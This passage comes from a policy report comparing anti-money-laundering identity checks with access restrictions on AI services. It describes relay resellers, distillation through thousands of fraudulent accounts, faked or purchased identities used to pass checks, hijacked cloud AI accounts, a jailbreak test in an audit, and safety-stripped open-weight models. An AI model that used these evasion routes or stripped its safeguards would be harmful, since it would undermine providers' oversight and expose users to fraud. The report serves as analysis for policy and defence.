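| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Firms did not check the riskier customers more. Findley and colleagues stress that firms asked corruption-risk customers for certified ID less often than low-risk ones (15.2 percent of emails against 18.9), but most of that gap comes from firms that never answered. Among firms that replied, 33 percent asked the corruption-risk customers for certified ID and 34 percent asked the low-risk ones. But fewer firms answered customers with the terrorism profile, and fewer offered to set up a company for them without asking for ID.

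The researchers also calculated that, to get one offer of an untraceable company, low-risk customers would have to approach about 12 firms on average, corruption-risk customers about 11, and terrorism-risk customers 18 or 19. The check therefore requires someone who looks like a terrorist financier to send only a few more emails than other customers.

A firm's location mattered more than who the customer was. To be offered a company without showing ID, a customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or 8 in rich ones. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. Only 10 of the 1,722 US firms sampled met the international standard. Mentioning possible FATF penalties had no clear effect on firms outside the US, but mentioning the US tax authority in emails to American firms cut the share that drew an offer without ID from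 11.1 to 7.6 percent. These results suggest that identity checks can work when someone enforces them.

More than half of the emails got no answer, and some firms might have been using silence to turn away suspicious customers. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with how risky the customer seemed.

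The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later. They also tested company sellers rather than banks, but they later registered a dozen real shell companies around the world and approached banks too. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only slightly, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), which describes an early version of the study, reports that about a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't say that these had to identify the real owner. With the riskiest customers, banks tended to accept or refuse outright instead of investigating.

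When the team repeated the shell-company test in 2020 and 2021, 10.0 percent of emails led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 percent. Requests for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The second list of firms was different, so Findley, Gullo and colleagues don't put much weight on the apparent decline in compliance. But a decade of new laws on company ownership had produced no visible improvement.

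### How much criminal money the checks intercept

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system has an impact of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances. The estimate divides the money that authorities intercept by total criminal funds. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), which quotes the figures, authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for every dollar intercepted.

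Other estimates are higher but still very low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2011) put the share of illicit flows that authorities seize and freeze at less than 1 percent, and Judge and Kashyap cite its figure as 0.2 percent. Europol's *Does crime still pay* estimated that authorities in the European Union froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent.

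Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive. The amount seized is fairly well known, but the total amount of criminal money is mostly guesswork. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) cites the usual range of 2 to 5 percent of world economic output. The top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, so the interception rate is uncertain by at least that factor.

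Judge and Kashyap's more basic objection is that seizures can be a misleading measure of success. If checks deter people from laundering money, there is less to seize, and a useless system might seize large sums because so much criminal money passes through it. Seizures also leave out some benefits. After 2009, more than 100,000 US taxpayers used an amnesty and related programmes to disclose secret offshore accounts, and paid over $11 billion. Judge and Kashyap see this as evidence both of the value of good enforcement and of how much had previously escaped it.

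European officials and prosecutors disagree even about the purpose of the system. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked them what it was, and their answers ranged from fighting drug crime to complying with FATF's recommendations.

Investigators say that reports from banks and other businesses help them. In a survey of six US agencies, 72 percent of staff said they had used these reports in existing investigations. The US tax authority found that over 83 percent of the criminal cases it recommended for prosecution in three years had a main suspect who appeared in such a report. This is limited evidence that the reports helped, because businesses file millions of them a year and investigators might have caught many of these suspects anyway. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is clearly better than nothing but falls well short of what it could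 do.

An interception rate of 0.1 percent is a share of money, so it doesn't mean that r, which is a share of people, is 99.9 percent. A drug dealer who gives up on banks and hides cash in a wall has lost something, even if the police never find the cash.

Countries also score low on effectiveness in FATF's own reviews. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) calculated that their average score fell from 30 percent in 2021 to 28 percent in 2024. But FATF had added 63 countries to its reviews and had not rescored the earlier ones, so the fall probably reflects lower scores among the new countries rather than worsening checks.

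### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Checking customers is expensive. Judge and Kashyap cite an industry survey's estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022, up from $214 billion two years earlier. A bank can save some of this money by "de-risking", which means turning away a whole category of customers instead of judging each one. Suppose a small charity's account earns a bank $300 a year and the extra checks cost $500. The bank loses $200 a year on the account even if it is certain the charity is honest.

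*Regulation of Selection Technologies* (Obidzinski and Verdier, 2026) cites reports from several jurisdictions that charities and other non-profit organisations struggle to open or keep accounts because banks prefer strict exclusion rules. Money-transfer firms are hard for banks to assess because a bank can see the firm's transactions but may know little about the people sending the money. De-risking can also affect a whole country. Local banks often need an account at an American bank to handle dollars, and since 2001 US law has required extra checks on such accounts. If the American bank closes one, it cuts off all the local bank's customers, most of whom it has never assessed.

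The shell-company experiment gives a rough idea of how much an honest person can lose by having a profile that looks risky. Firms offered a company, with or without ID, in response to 44 percent of the low-risk emails and 32 percent of the terrorism-risk ones. A real consultant to Muslim charities would get about 28 percent fewer offers than a Norwegian consultant. The consultant could write to more firms and would need only about three emails, on average, to get an offer, so the 28 percent isn't an exit rate. Someone who has lost access to the only bank in town may have no other bank to try.

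Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to financial services. They think the current system is inefficient enough that governments could improve it considerably before having to sacrifice any of the three.

### When penalties drive out the honest customers

Governments usually punish banks for accepting criminals but rarely for rejecting honest people. Obidzinski and Verdier, economists at Paris-Panthéon-Assas University, modeled mathematically how this affects the mix of customers.

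In the model, one bank offers a better service than its rivals, which offer a basic service free and check nobody. People first decide whether to obey the law. The bank can't see that decision and screens applicants imperfectly, so it rejects some honest people and accepts some dishonest ones. Everyone it rejects has to use the basic service, and dishonest people it detects also pay a fine.

Dishonest people are willing to pay more because they have more money to put through the account. Let y be a person's lawful income, b the extra gain from breaking the law, and Δ the advantage of the better service. An honest person values the service at (1 + Δ)y, and a dishonest one at

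(1 + Δ)(y + b).

For example, suppose that y and b are both $50,000 and Δ is 2 percent. The better service is then worth $1,000 more than the basic one to the honest person and $2,000 more to the dishonest one. At a price of $1,200, every honest customer leaves, while the dishonest ones stay unless the risk of detection deters them. This is adverse selection by price, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

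Wrongful rejections make things worse because they reduce the reward for honesty. If the price is $600, an honest customer gains $400 from the better service, so anyone who could make less than $400 by breaking the law is better off obeying it. But if the bank wrongly rejects a quarter of honest applicants, the expected gain falls to $300, and people who could make between $300 and $400 illegally no longer have enough reason to obey.

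The paper's main result is that a profit-seeking bank chooses the wrong price and the wrong quality of screening for society, because it ignores most of the harm to crime victims and to the honest people it rejects. Raising the penalty for accepting dishonest customers doesn't reliably fix this. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a high penalty leaves the bank with only dishonest customers, because the bank covers the penalty by charging more than honest people will pay. In another, the bank serves both groups at a low penalty, only honest customers at a moderate one, and only dishonest customers at a high one.

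Obidzinski and Verdier conclude that a regulator needs at least two tools to get the right mix. It could combine the usual penalty with a cap on prices, a penalty for rejecting honest customers or a fine on dishonest customers. They also discuss an earlier model by the economist Takáts, in which higher fines make banks report so many transactions that the reports become less informative.

The examples depend on their assumed numbers, and the model has only one bank that offers the better service. A real bank that raised its fees that far would lose honest customers to competitors long before only criminals remained. A more realistic danger is that the bank keeps its prices and rejects anyone who looks expensive to check, as happens with the charities.

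### Forged documents and synthetic faces

Many banks now check identity online by comparing a photo of a document with a selfie or short video, and AI can generate convincing versions of both. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 tools that replace one person's face with another's. Only five worked in real time, and only three of those seemed suitable for deceiving a live check. Most of the 17 were made for entertainment or other creative work.

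According to the review's summary, some tools can already undermine online identity checks. But the findings on face-swapping come from the tools' own websites and documentation, not from tests, and sellers have an interest in exaggerating. The researchers also reviewed eight tools for getting fake video into a check, and judged most of them unlikely to defeat modern systems reliably. But they collected the tools between July 2024 and April 2025, and image generation has improved a great deal since then.

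The commercial tools for faking the video cost between about $10 and $3,000. The user also needs a matching document and the skill to make everything work together. If getting past a check takes a few hundred dollars and several failed attempts, the check will stop someone who wants to cause trouble for fun, but not a gang that expects to steal $50,000 through the account.

### Consequences for AI providers

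Identity checks make misuse harder but not impossible, for AI providers as well as banks. Anthropic already asks some Claude users for identification, and its permission tiers require more evidence for more dangerous capabilities. Providers also face a version of banking's beneficial-owner problem. Verifying the account holder isn't enough, because a company can pass every check and then let strangers use its account, as a relay service does.

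The provider of a hosted AI model has one advantage over a bank, because it sees what the customer is asking for, while a bank sees an amount, a date and the name of a recipient. The provider therefore has less need to rely on crude signs of risk such as nationality, which the firms in the shell-company experiment used badly. A provider that rejects everyone from a certain country gives up that advantage.

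Penalties affect whom providers reject. As the June 2026 order showed, AI providers are under more pressure to keep hostile users out than to let careful ones in. Obidzinski and Verdier's model suggests that a provider under such one-sided pressure will turn away customers who cost more to check than they bring in, starting with small firms and independent researchers. A deadline for decisions, an independent appeal or a duty to publish the number of wrongful rejections would create some pressure to let careful users in.

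The results also depend heavily on the least strict provider. If one firm in twelve sells companies without asking for ID, a customer who writes to twelve firms chosen at random has about a 65 percent chance of at least one such offer (1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 0.65). If regulators shut down half of the lax firms, the customer needs about 24 emails for the same chance. Stricter checks at the other firms would not change these odds much. Judge and Kashyap describe a similar problem in US finance, where supervisors watch banks much more closely than money-transfer firms, which gives criminals a reason to use money-transfer firms.

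However, pressure on the least strict places can work. Governments spent years pushing tax havens to tighten their rules, and by 2010 firms there asked for ID more often than firms in the rich countries that had done most of the pushing. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that firms in tax havens responded when an email mentioned international law. An international standard for AI providers would need to apply to the countries that wrote it, too.

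In one respect, the comparison makes the outlook for AI seem worse than it is. A shell company set up by a careless firm hides its owner as well as one set up by a careful firm, and often better, but a hostile user who has to turn to a careless AI provider may get a weaker model.

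## How people get around limits on AI services

The largest documented market for evading AI restrictions serves people in China, where many programmers and researchers want American models that the developers refuse to sell them.

### From region blocks to identity checks

OpenAI never offered its API in China, and in summer 2024 it began blocking requests from there. It also excludes Russia and Iran from its API, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Anthropic excludes China too, and asks new customers for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address.

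*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how Anthropic then closed two gaps in its restrictions. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy access until 5 September 2025, when Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. In April 2026 it began checking the identity of selected users.

The ownership rule mostly affects established firms. The Singapore office of a Chinese company can no longer use Claude legitimately, but a student in Shanghai who buys access from a relay service notices no change. The identity check doesn't affect the student either, because the relay's supplier passes the check for them.

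If careful users are defined as those who obey access restrictions, Claude has no careful users in mainland China. Under that definition, everyone who still uses it there counts as careless or hostile, however ordinary their work.

Relay services also break Chinese law, which requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that most small relays go unpunished, but larger ones face more risk. This gives operators a reason to stay small, and many small services are harder to shut down than one large one.

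### How relay services make money

In China people call a relay service a "transfer station". It is in the middle of a supply chain whose participants mostly don't deal with each other directly. Account suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, and other merchants supply the phone numbers and payment cards for them. The relay operator pools the accounts, spreads customers' requests across them and takes payment in yuan. Resellers buy access wholesale and sell it in small packages on shopping sites. The final buyers include individual programmers, companies and people who build the model into their own apps.

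Few businesses own more than one or two links in this chain. If Anthropic bans one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian expects a replacement within hours.

Suppliers responded to identity checks by selling ways to pass them. Some use AI-generated documents and faces, as bank fraudsters do, while others recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. As a precedent, Qian cites a black market in iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Someone could later use the recruits' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruits with the legal trouble. Neither the exit rate, e, nor the retained-access rate, r, measures this harm. Nobody knows how common such recruitment is for AI accounts, since the evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research.

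A relay typically charges one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that would cost a dollar at the official price. According to the excerpts in skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, Matt Lenhard, who investigated the same market, found an offer on a price-comparison site of $3,333 in Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. That is less than 2 percent of the official price.

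Operators can charge so little partly because they pay little for access themselves, and other people bear some of the cost. They collect the free credit that providers give new customers, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit student and corporate discounts, and divide one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some accounts run on stolen credit cards. Willison (2026), in a post that summarises Lenhard's investigation, adds that some resellers send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

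Operators can also use a cheap model to answer a customer who paid for Anthropic's most expensive one. Requests cost more when a relay keeps switching accounts. A provider normally stores the earlier part of a long session and charges very little to reuse it, but a new account has nothing stored, so the customer pays the full rate for the same text again. Someone who pays 14 percent of the official rate but uses three times as much full-price text is in effect paying 42 percent.

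A third possible source of income is the customers' data. The operator can record every request and answer, and a programmer's sessions contain real code, the model's attempts to fix it, and evidence of which attempts worked, all of which is valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that operators use cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the records. Qian could not verify that operators sell them systematically. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no stated source circulate online, but they could have come from elsewhere.

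The market is well organised. Lenhard found affiliate programmes and a directory that runs a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays Lenhard tracked had a combined 3.6 million visits a month. That would be about 120,000 people if a typical customer visits once a day, or more than 800,000 if they visit once a week.

Similar services for English speakers seem to be smaller. *Free tokens for sale*, by the identity-software company Okta, reports that two of them, which had left their user counts exposed, each had fewer than 1,000 users. One charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price, mostly by exploiting credit that a cloud company gives new accounts. Many English speakers could open an official account, so low prices would attract some customers to relays even if no country were blocked.

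### What buyers actually get

Customers can't see which model answers them, so a dishonest relay has an advantage. Suppose a dollar's worth of genuine usage costs a relay 12 cents and it charges 14. If it secretly sends half the requests to a model that costs it 1 cent for the same usage, its average cost falls to 6.5 cents and its profit more than triples, so it can undercut an honest competitor. Zhang and colleagues compare relay operators to the used-car sellers in Akerlof's market for lemons.

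Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the German security research centre CISPA, were the first to systematically audit these services, which they call shadow APIs. They began with papers accepted in 2024 by two AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects used a language model's API. In 21 of the 92 (23 percent), the code sent requests to a relay.

They then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, which led to more projects and more relays, and continued until they found no new ones. They ended up with 17 services whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

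The 23 percent figure is the closest thing to a measured rate of relay use among researchers. It includes people in countries with no restrictions, so the rate among blocked researchers is probably higher. The 187 papers are harder to interpret, because the search started from known relays and could find only public code. Researchers also wrote many of the ICLR papers in 2023, before OpenAI began blocking Chinese requests, so some probably used relays because they couldn't open or pay for an official account.

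Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services. They bought access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 combinations of service and model, or "endpoints". To identify the model behind each endpoint, they sent it a standard set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because they resembled some other model more than the advertised one.

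| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro at all three services |
| The advertised model, but with unusually large differences | 3 | GPT-5-mini at one service |
| A weaker model | 6 | GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| A larger or newer model | 4 | GPT-5-mini that resembled GPT-5 |
| Another version of the same model | 1 | An older release of DeepSeek's chat model |

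A failed check therefore doesn't always mean a worse model, but customers who got a newer one could still lose money. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently running its successor.

The fingerprinting method is fairly reliable at detecting a mismatch. When the researchers tested it on six endpoints of their own, whose models they knew, it wrongly failed an honest endpoint 3 percent of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the eleven failures would be a false alarm. The method is less reliable at naming the substitute. The two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on difficult competition mathematics, much better than expected for such a small model, so those services may have been using a stronger one.

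On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through Google's official API but only about 37 percent through each of the three relays. Its score on a test of legal reasoning fell by more than 40 points.

Qian cites the medical result as an example of model swapping, but the fingerprints of all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the model wasn't swapped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model and saved money by limiting how much it could reason before answering. The three services' scores were so similar that a shared supplier or a common software setting may also be responsible.

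Other models lost much less. On the science and mathematics tests, the best of the three services averaged 2.6 points below the official APIs and the worst 9.8 points.

The audit found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. Customers also can't easily judge a relay by its owner's reputation, because the individuals who run 15 of the 17 don't clearly identify themselves. Four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

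### Honest purposes on a riskier channel

Most people who use a relay to write conference papers or debug software are not trying to hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues do not treat relay use in itself as misconduct, because researchers may be unable to get or afford official access and are under pressure to publish. Many would have been careful users if they had been able to get official access.

Using a relay exposes users, and people who depend on their work, to new risks. A programmer may reveal a client's code to an anonymous operator who can sell it. A scientist may publish results attributed to a model that didn't produce them. A safety researcher may conclude that a model is safer than it is. When the audit tried a known jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the answers from the relays scored about 0.67.

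The provider also can no longer tell individual users apart. If a relay spreads 100 customers across 50 accounts, a dangerous project may look like scattered questions from many people, and closing one account inconveniences many customers without stopping any of them. When the relay uses the real model, the requests still run on the provider's computers, where filters can block them. Anthropic's investigation of the biology platform began with a request blocked this way. Qian's claim that the relay operator, and not the provider, controls how the model runs for these customers is therefore too strong in such cases.

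Ordinary customers also help hostile ones by providing most of the demand that keeps prices low and operators in business, and by making hostile requests harder to spot. A relay that served only criminals would be smaller, more expensive and more conspicuous, like EncroChat. Blocking a whole country may therefore raise r everywhere, because it gives many honest people a reason to buy services that hostile users from any country can also use.

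Lifting the blocks would shrink this market but not end it, since relays also compete on price. Zhang and colleagues propose academic discounts and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. Both would move researchers back to accounts the provider can monitor. Collaborations wouldn't require the provider to sell to a blocked region, but they do require a foreign colleague, which a student or a small company may not have.

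### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Some of the relays' customers want to use the model's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict distillation in their terms of service, so a company that does it on a large scale through false accounts counts as a hostile user even if its own model is harmless.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests focused on skills such as reasoning, programming and using other software. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours,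 so it got access almost as soon as paying customers did.

The developers reached Claude through commercial relays. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect.

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, request data and other companies' observations, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It has not published enough for outsiders to check these claims, and it competes with all three companies. None of them had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

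Anthropic responded in part by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Students, independent researchers and small firms depend on the same programmes, so they also face stricter checks because of MiniMax's evasion.

In April the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of models built this way might not last. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that China's embassy denied the accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

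### The September advisory and the replies

In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies objected to the misuse of accounts and attempts to bypass providers' controls, not to distillation itself, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

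The advisory describes relays as one of several routes, along with cloud companies and resellers that remove identifying information. When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The advisory also calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. It says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

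One of the agencies' recommendations could harm careful users. The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A careful user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. Relay customers might be affected too, since their requests come from the same accounts as the distillers'.

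None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on the country's AI development. In November, Reuters reported a more detailed Chinese defence in an article that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials were open to acting against the theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments.

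Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a way to measure distillation's contribution.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe how developers use the answers. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each, so eight of them could have supplied 5,000 answers. Developers could finish a project of this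 size before a provider noticed anything unusual.

Someone who distils a model can keep the benefit after a ban, because they can reuse its answers to train new models. But AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily would have to wait for other people's breakthroughs.

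Distillation also affects people who never evade a restriction. Z.ai made GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after hosted models refused to help, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. If distillation improved such models, a few companies' evasion gave everyone a better unrestricted substitute. That would raise r, and lower e for careful users whose employers allow Chinese models.

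### Using someone else's account

A hostile user can also steal access from a customer who has it. The security company CrowdStrike calls this "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) involved. In a campaign in May 2026, an attacker took over an identity in a cloud service and gave it administrator rights. The service required customers to submit a form describing their intended use before it unlocked its AI models, and the attacker did so. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), the attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed the traffic.

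An identity check on the real customer would not have prevented this, because the attacker was using that customer's existing account. The form didn't help either, since it relied on applicants to tell the truth. The limit on the number of requests did reduce the damage, and it would rarely affect a careful user, who has no reason to send 1,700 requests a second.

CrowdStrike (2026) says the campaign caused large financial and operational harm but does not explain what the attacker wanted the model for. It also reports that methods of gaining access to AI models made up 16 percent of the AI attack techniques it saw in the year to June. This is a share of techniques, so it doesn't show how many hostile users rely on stolen accounts. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

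Some stolen access probably ends up in relays' account pools, but Qian found no reliable way to estimate how much. Lenhard expects identity checks at companies such as Anthropic to push more abuse onto businesses that build products on their models. Willison, a programmer, was already wary of publishing AI applications in case strangers ran up a large bill, and says the relay market has increased that risk. Willison wants providers to let customers set a strict spending limit. Until they do, some careful developers may keep useful tools private because of restrictions that never applied to them.

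### How much access evaders keep

Anyone willing to compare services can evade these restrictions fairly easily. In the CISPA audit, each of the eight models matched its advertised identity on at least one of the three services, although one match was loose. A skilled buyer could test several relays and keep the best. Someone who chose an endpoint at random had a one-in-four chance of getting what looked like a weaker model, and might never find out.

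Suppose a provider shuts out 100 hostile users and 60 of them look for a relay. If all 60 choose at random and stay with their first choice, about 45 get a model roughly as good as the one they lost, and r is 45 percent. If all 60 test and switch, r is 60 percent. That figure may be too high, because a relay can run the right model and still deliver poor answers, as the medical test showed. The jailbreak results also suggest that some hostile users get less harmful help than they would from the official model.

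Bans make evasion more expensive, and identity checks should too. If each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report had needed a purchased identity at $30, the identities would have cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. An AI developer could easily afford this for long programming sessions, but it would wipe out much of the discount for a student asking short questions. Closing accounts twice as fast would double the cost per exchange. These restrictions may therefore drive out ordinary customers before well-funded distillers.

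A careful user needs only one account, while a relay needs many, so a small obstacle to opening each account hinders the relay far more. Okta suggests requiring passkeys, which tie a login to a physical device and are hard to create or share in bulk. It says it has not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it follows. But Okta sells passkey software, and fraudsters have had little reason to try passkeys because few services require them. A passkey is less intrusive than a passport check because it doesn't reveal the user's name or nationality. For the same reason, it wouldn't stop a determined person from opening one account.

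Published counts of accounts, visits and papers include only people who found a way around the restrictions, so they don't show what share of hostile users gave up. Providers could count the people who abandon an application when it asks for identification, but many of them would be honest people who didn't want to send a selfie, and some of the others would soon return through a relay.

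## Who uses open-weight models and who uses hosted ones

If restrictions on hosted models push hostile users to open-weight ones, the retained-access rate, r, stays high and providers can no longer monitor the people they most want to watch. Nobody has tracked hostile users from one kind of model to the other, so the evidence is indirect.

Open-weight models can also be hosted. Many companies run them on their own computers and sell access through an API, as Anthropic does with Claude, a closed model. The useful comparison is therefore between open-weight models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company is outside the developer's control, but the host can still log requests and close accounts.

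### What ordinary traffic looks like

OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of open and closed models through a single account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, examines more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The team did not see what people wrote, only records of the model, time, number of tokens and billing location. To learn what people used the models for, they relied on a Google classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25 percent of prompts.

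Closed models handled about 70 percent of the tokens on average. Open-weight models from China averaged 13.0 percent and those from elsewhere 13.7 percent, but their combined share grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese models accounted for most of the growth in the second half of that year. Their weekly share was as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 percent in some later weeks.

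Use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed high after the first few weeks. The timing suggests that good new models attracted customers, but it isn't evidence that restrictions on closed models drove them away. Restrictions may still have had some effect, because a customer tired of refusals also needs a good alternative before leaving.

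Aubakirova and colleagues were struck by the popularity of creative roleplay, in which the user and model act out a story. Their roleplay category includes everything the classifier labelled as adult content. Some closed models refuse to write sexual scenes, so part of this traffic may well come from people who left those models because of the restriction. Most of these people are not hostile. Someone who moves to a model that permits erotic fiction is following the rules, so the first provider has lost a careful user.

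### What the OpenRouter figures leave out

OpenRouter's data exclude people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and the most secretive users are likely to be among them. The data also exclude everyone who buys directly from a developer. A company that uses only Claude has little reason to go through a marketplace, so the figures may understate the share of closed models worldwide. Nobody knows whether the data omit more open-weight use or more closed use.

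Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of people using a model. A programming agent running overnight can use more tokens than a thousand people asking for recipes. If a few heavy users switch to an open-weight model, its share of tokens can jump even if almost everybody else doesn't switch.

The topic figures are especially unreliable for hostile use. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to it in return for a discount, and someone planning a fraud would presumably refuse.

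Price is the main alternative explanation for any move to open-weight models. A shop that wants a million product descriptions translated will choose a cheap model even if no provider has ever refused it anything. When a programmer leaves an expensive model soon after a refusal, the refusal may have caused the switch, or it may only have hastened one the programmer was going to make anyway.

The study ends in November 2025, so it is best used as a baseline. It predates both Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used when hosted models refused to help.

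### Counting safety-stripped models

People who only want to save money don't need a safety-stripped model, so the number of these models looks like a better measure of hostile demand. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages where people share models) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, most of them small enough to run on ordinary computers.

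The copies make the models hard to withdraw. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but the models that other accounts had also copied remain available.

Production of original safety-stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a new tool automated the work in late 2025. 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a safety-stripped model. New applications increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up several months before the new tool appeared, while ready-to-run models were becoming easier to install. Convenience explains both increases reasonably well, even without new restrictions on closed models.

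Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) made an earlier count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started with 1,218 models they knew were uncensored and used the family relationships among 17,104 models to find others. For example, a model trained on a dataset of harmful answers is probably uncensored, and so is a copy of it. They identified 11,598 uncensored models in all. They tested 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 4 percent.

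| | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 10a Labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11,598, including copies | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Only models from which someone removed the safeguards |
| GitHub applications | 229 | 1,643 |

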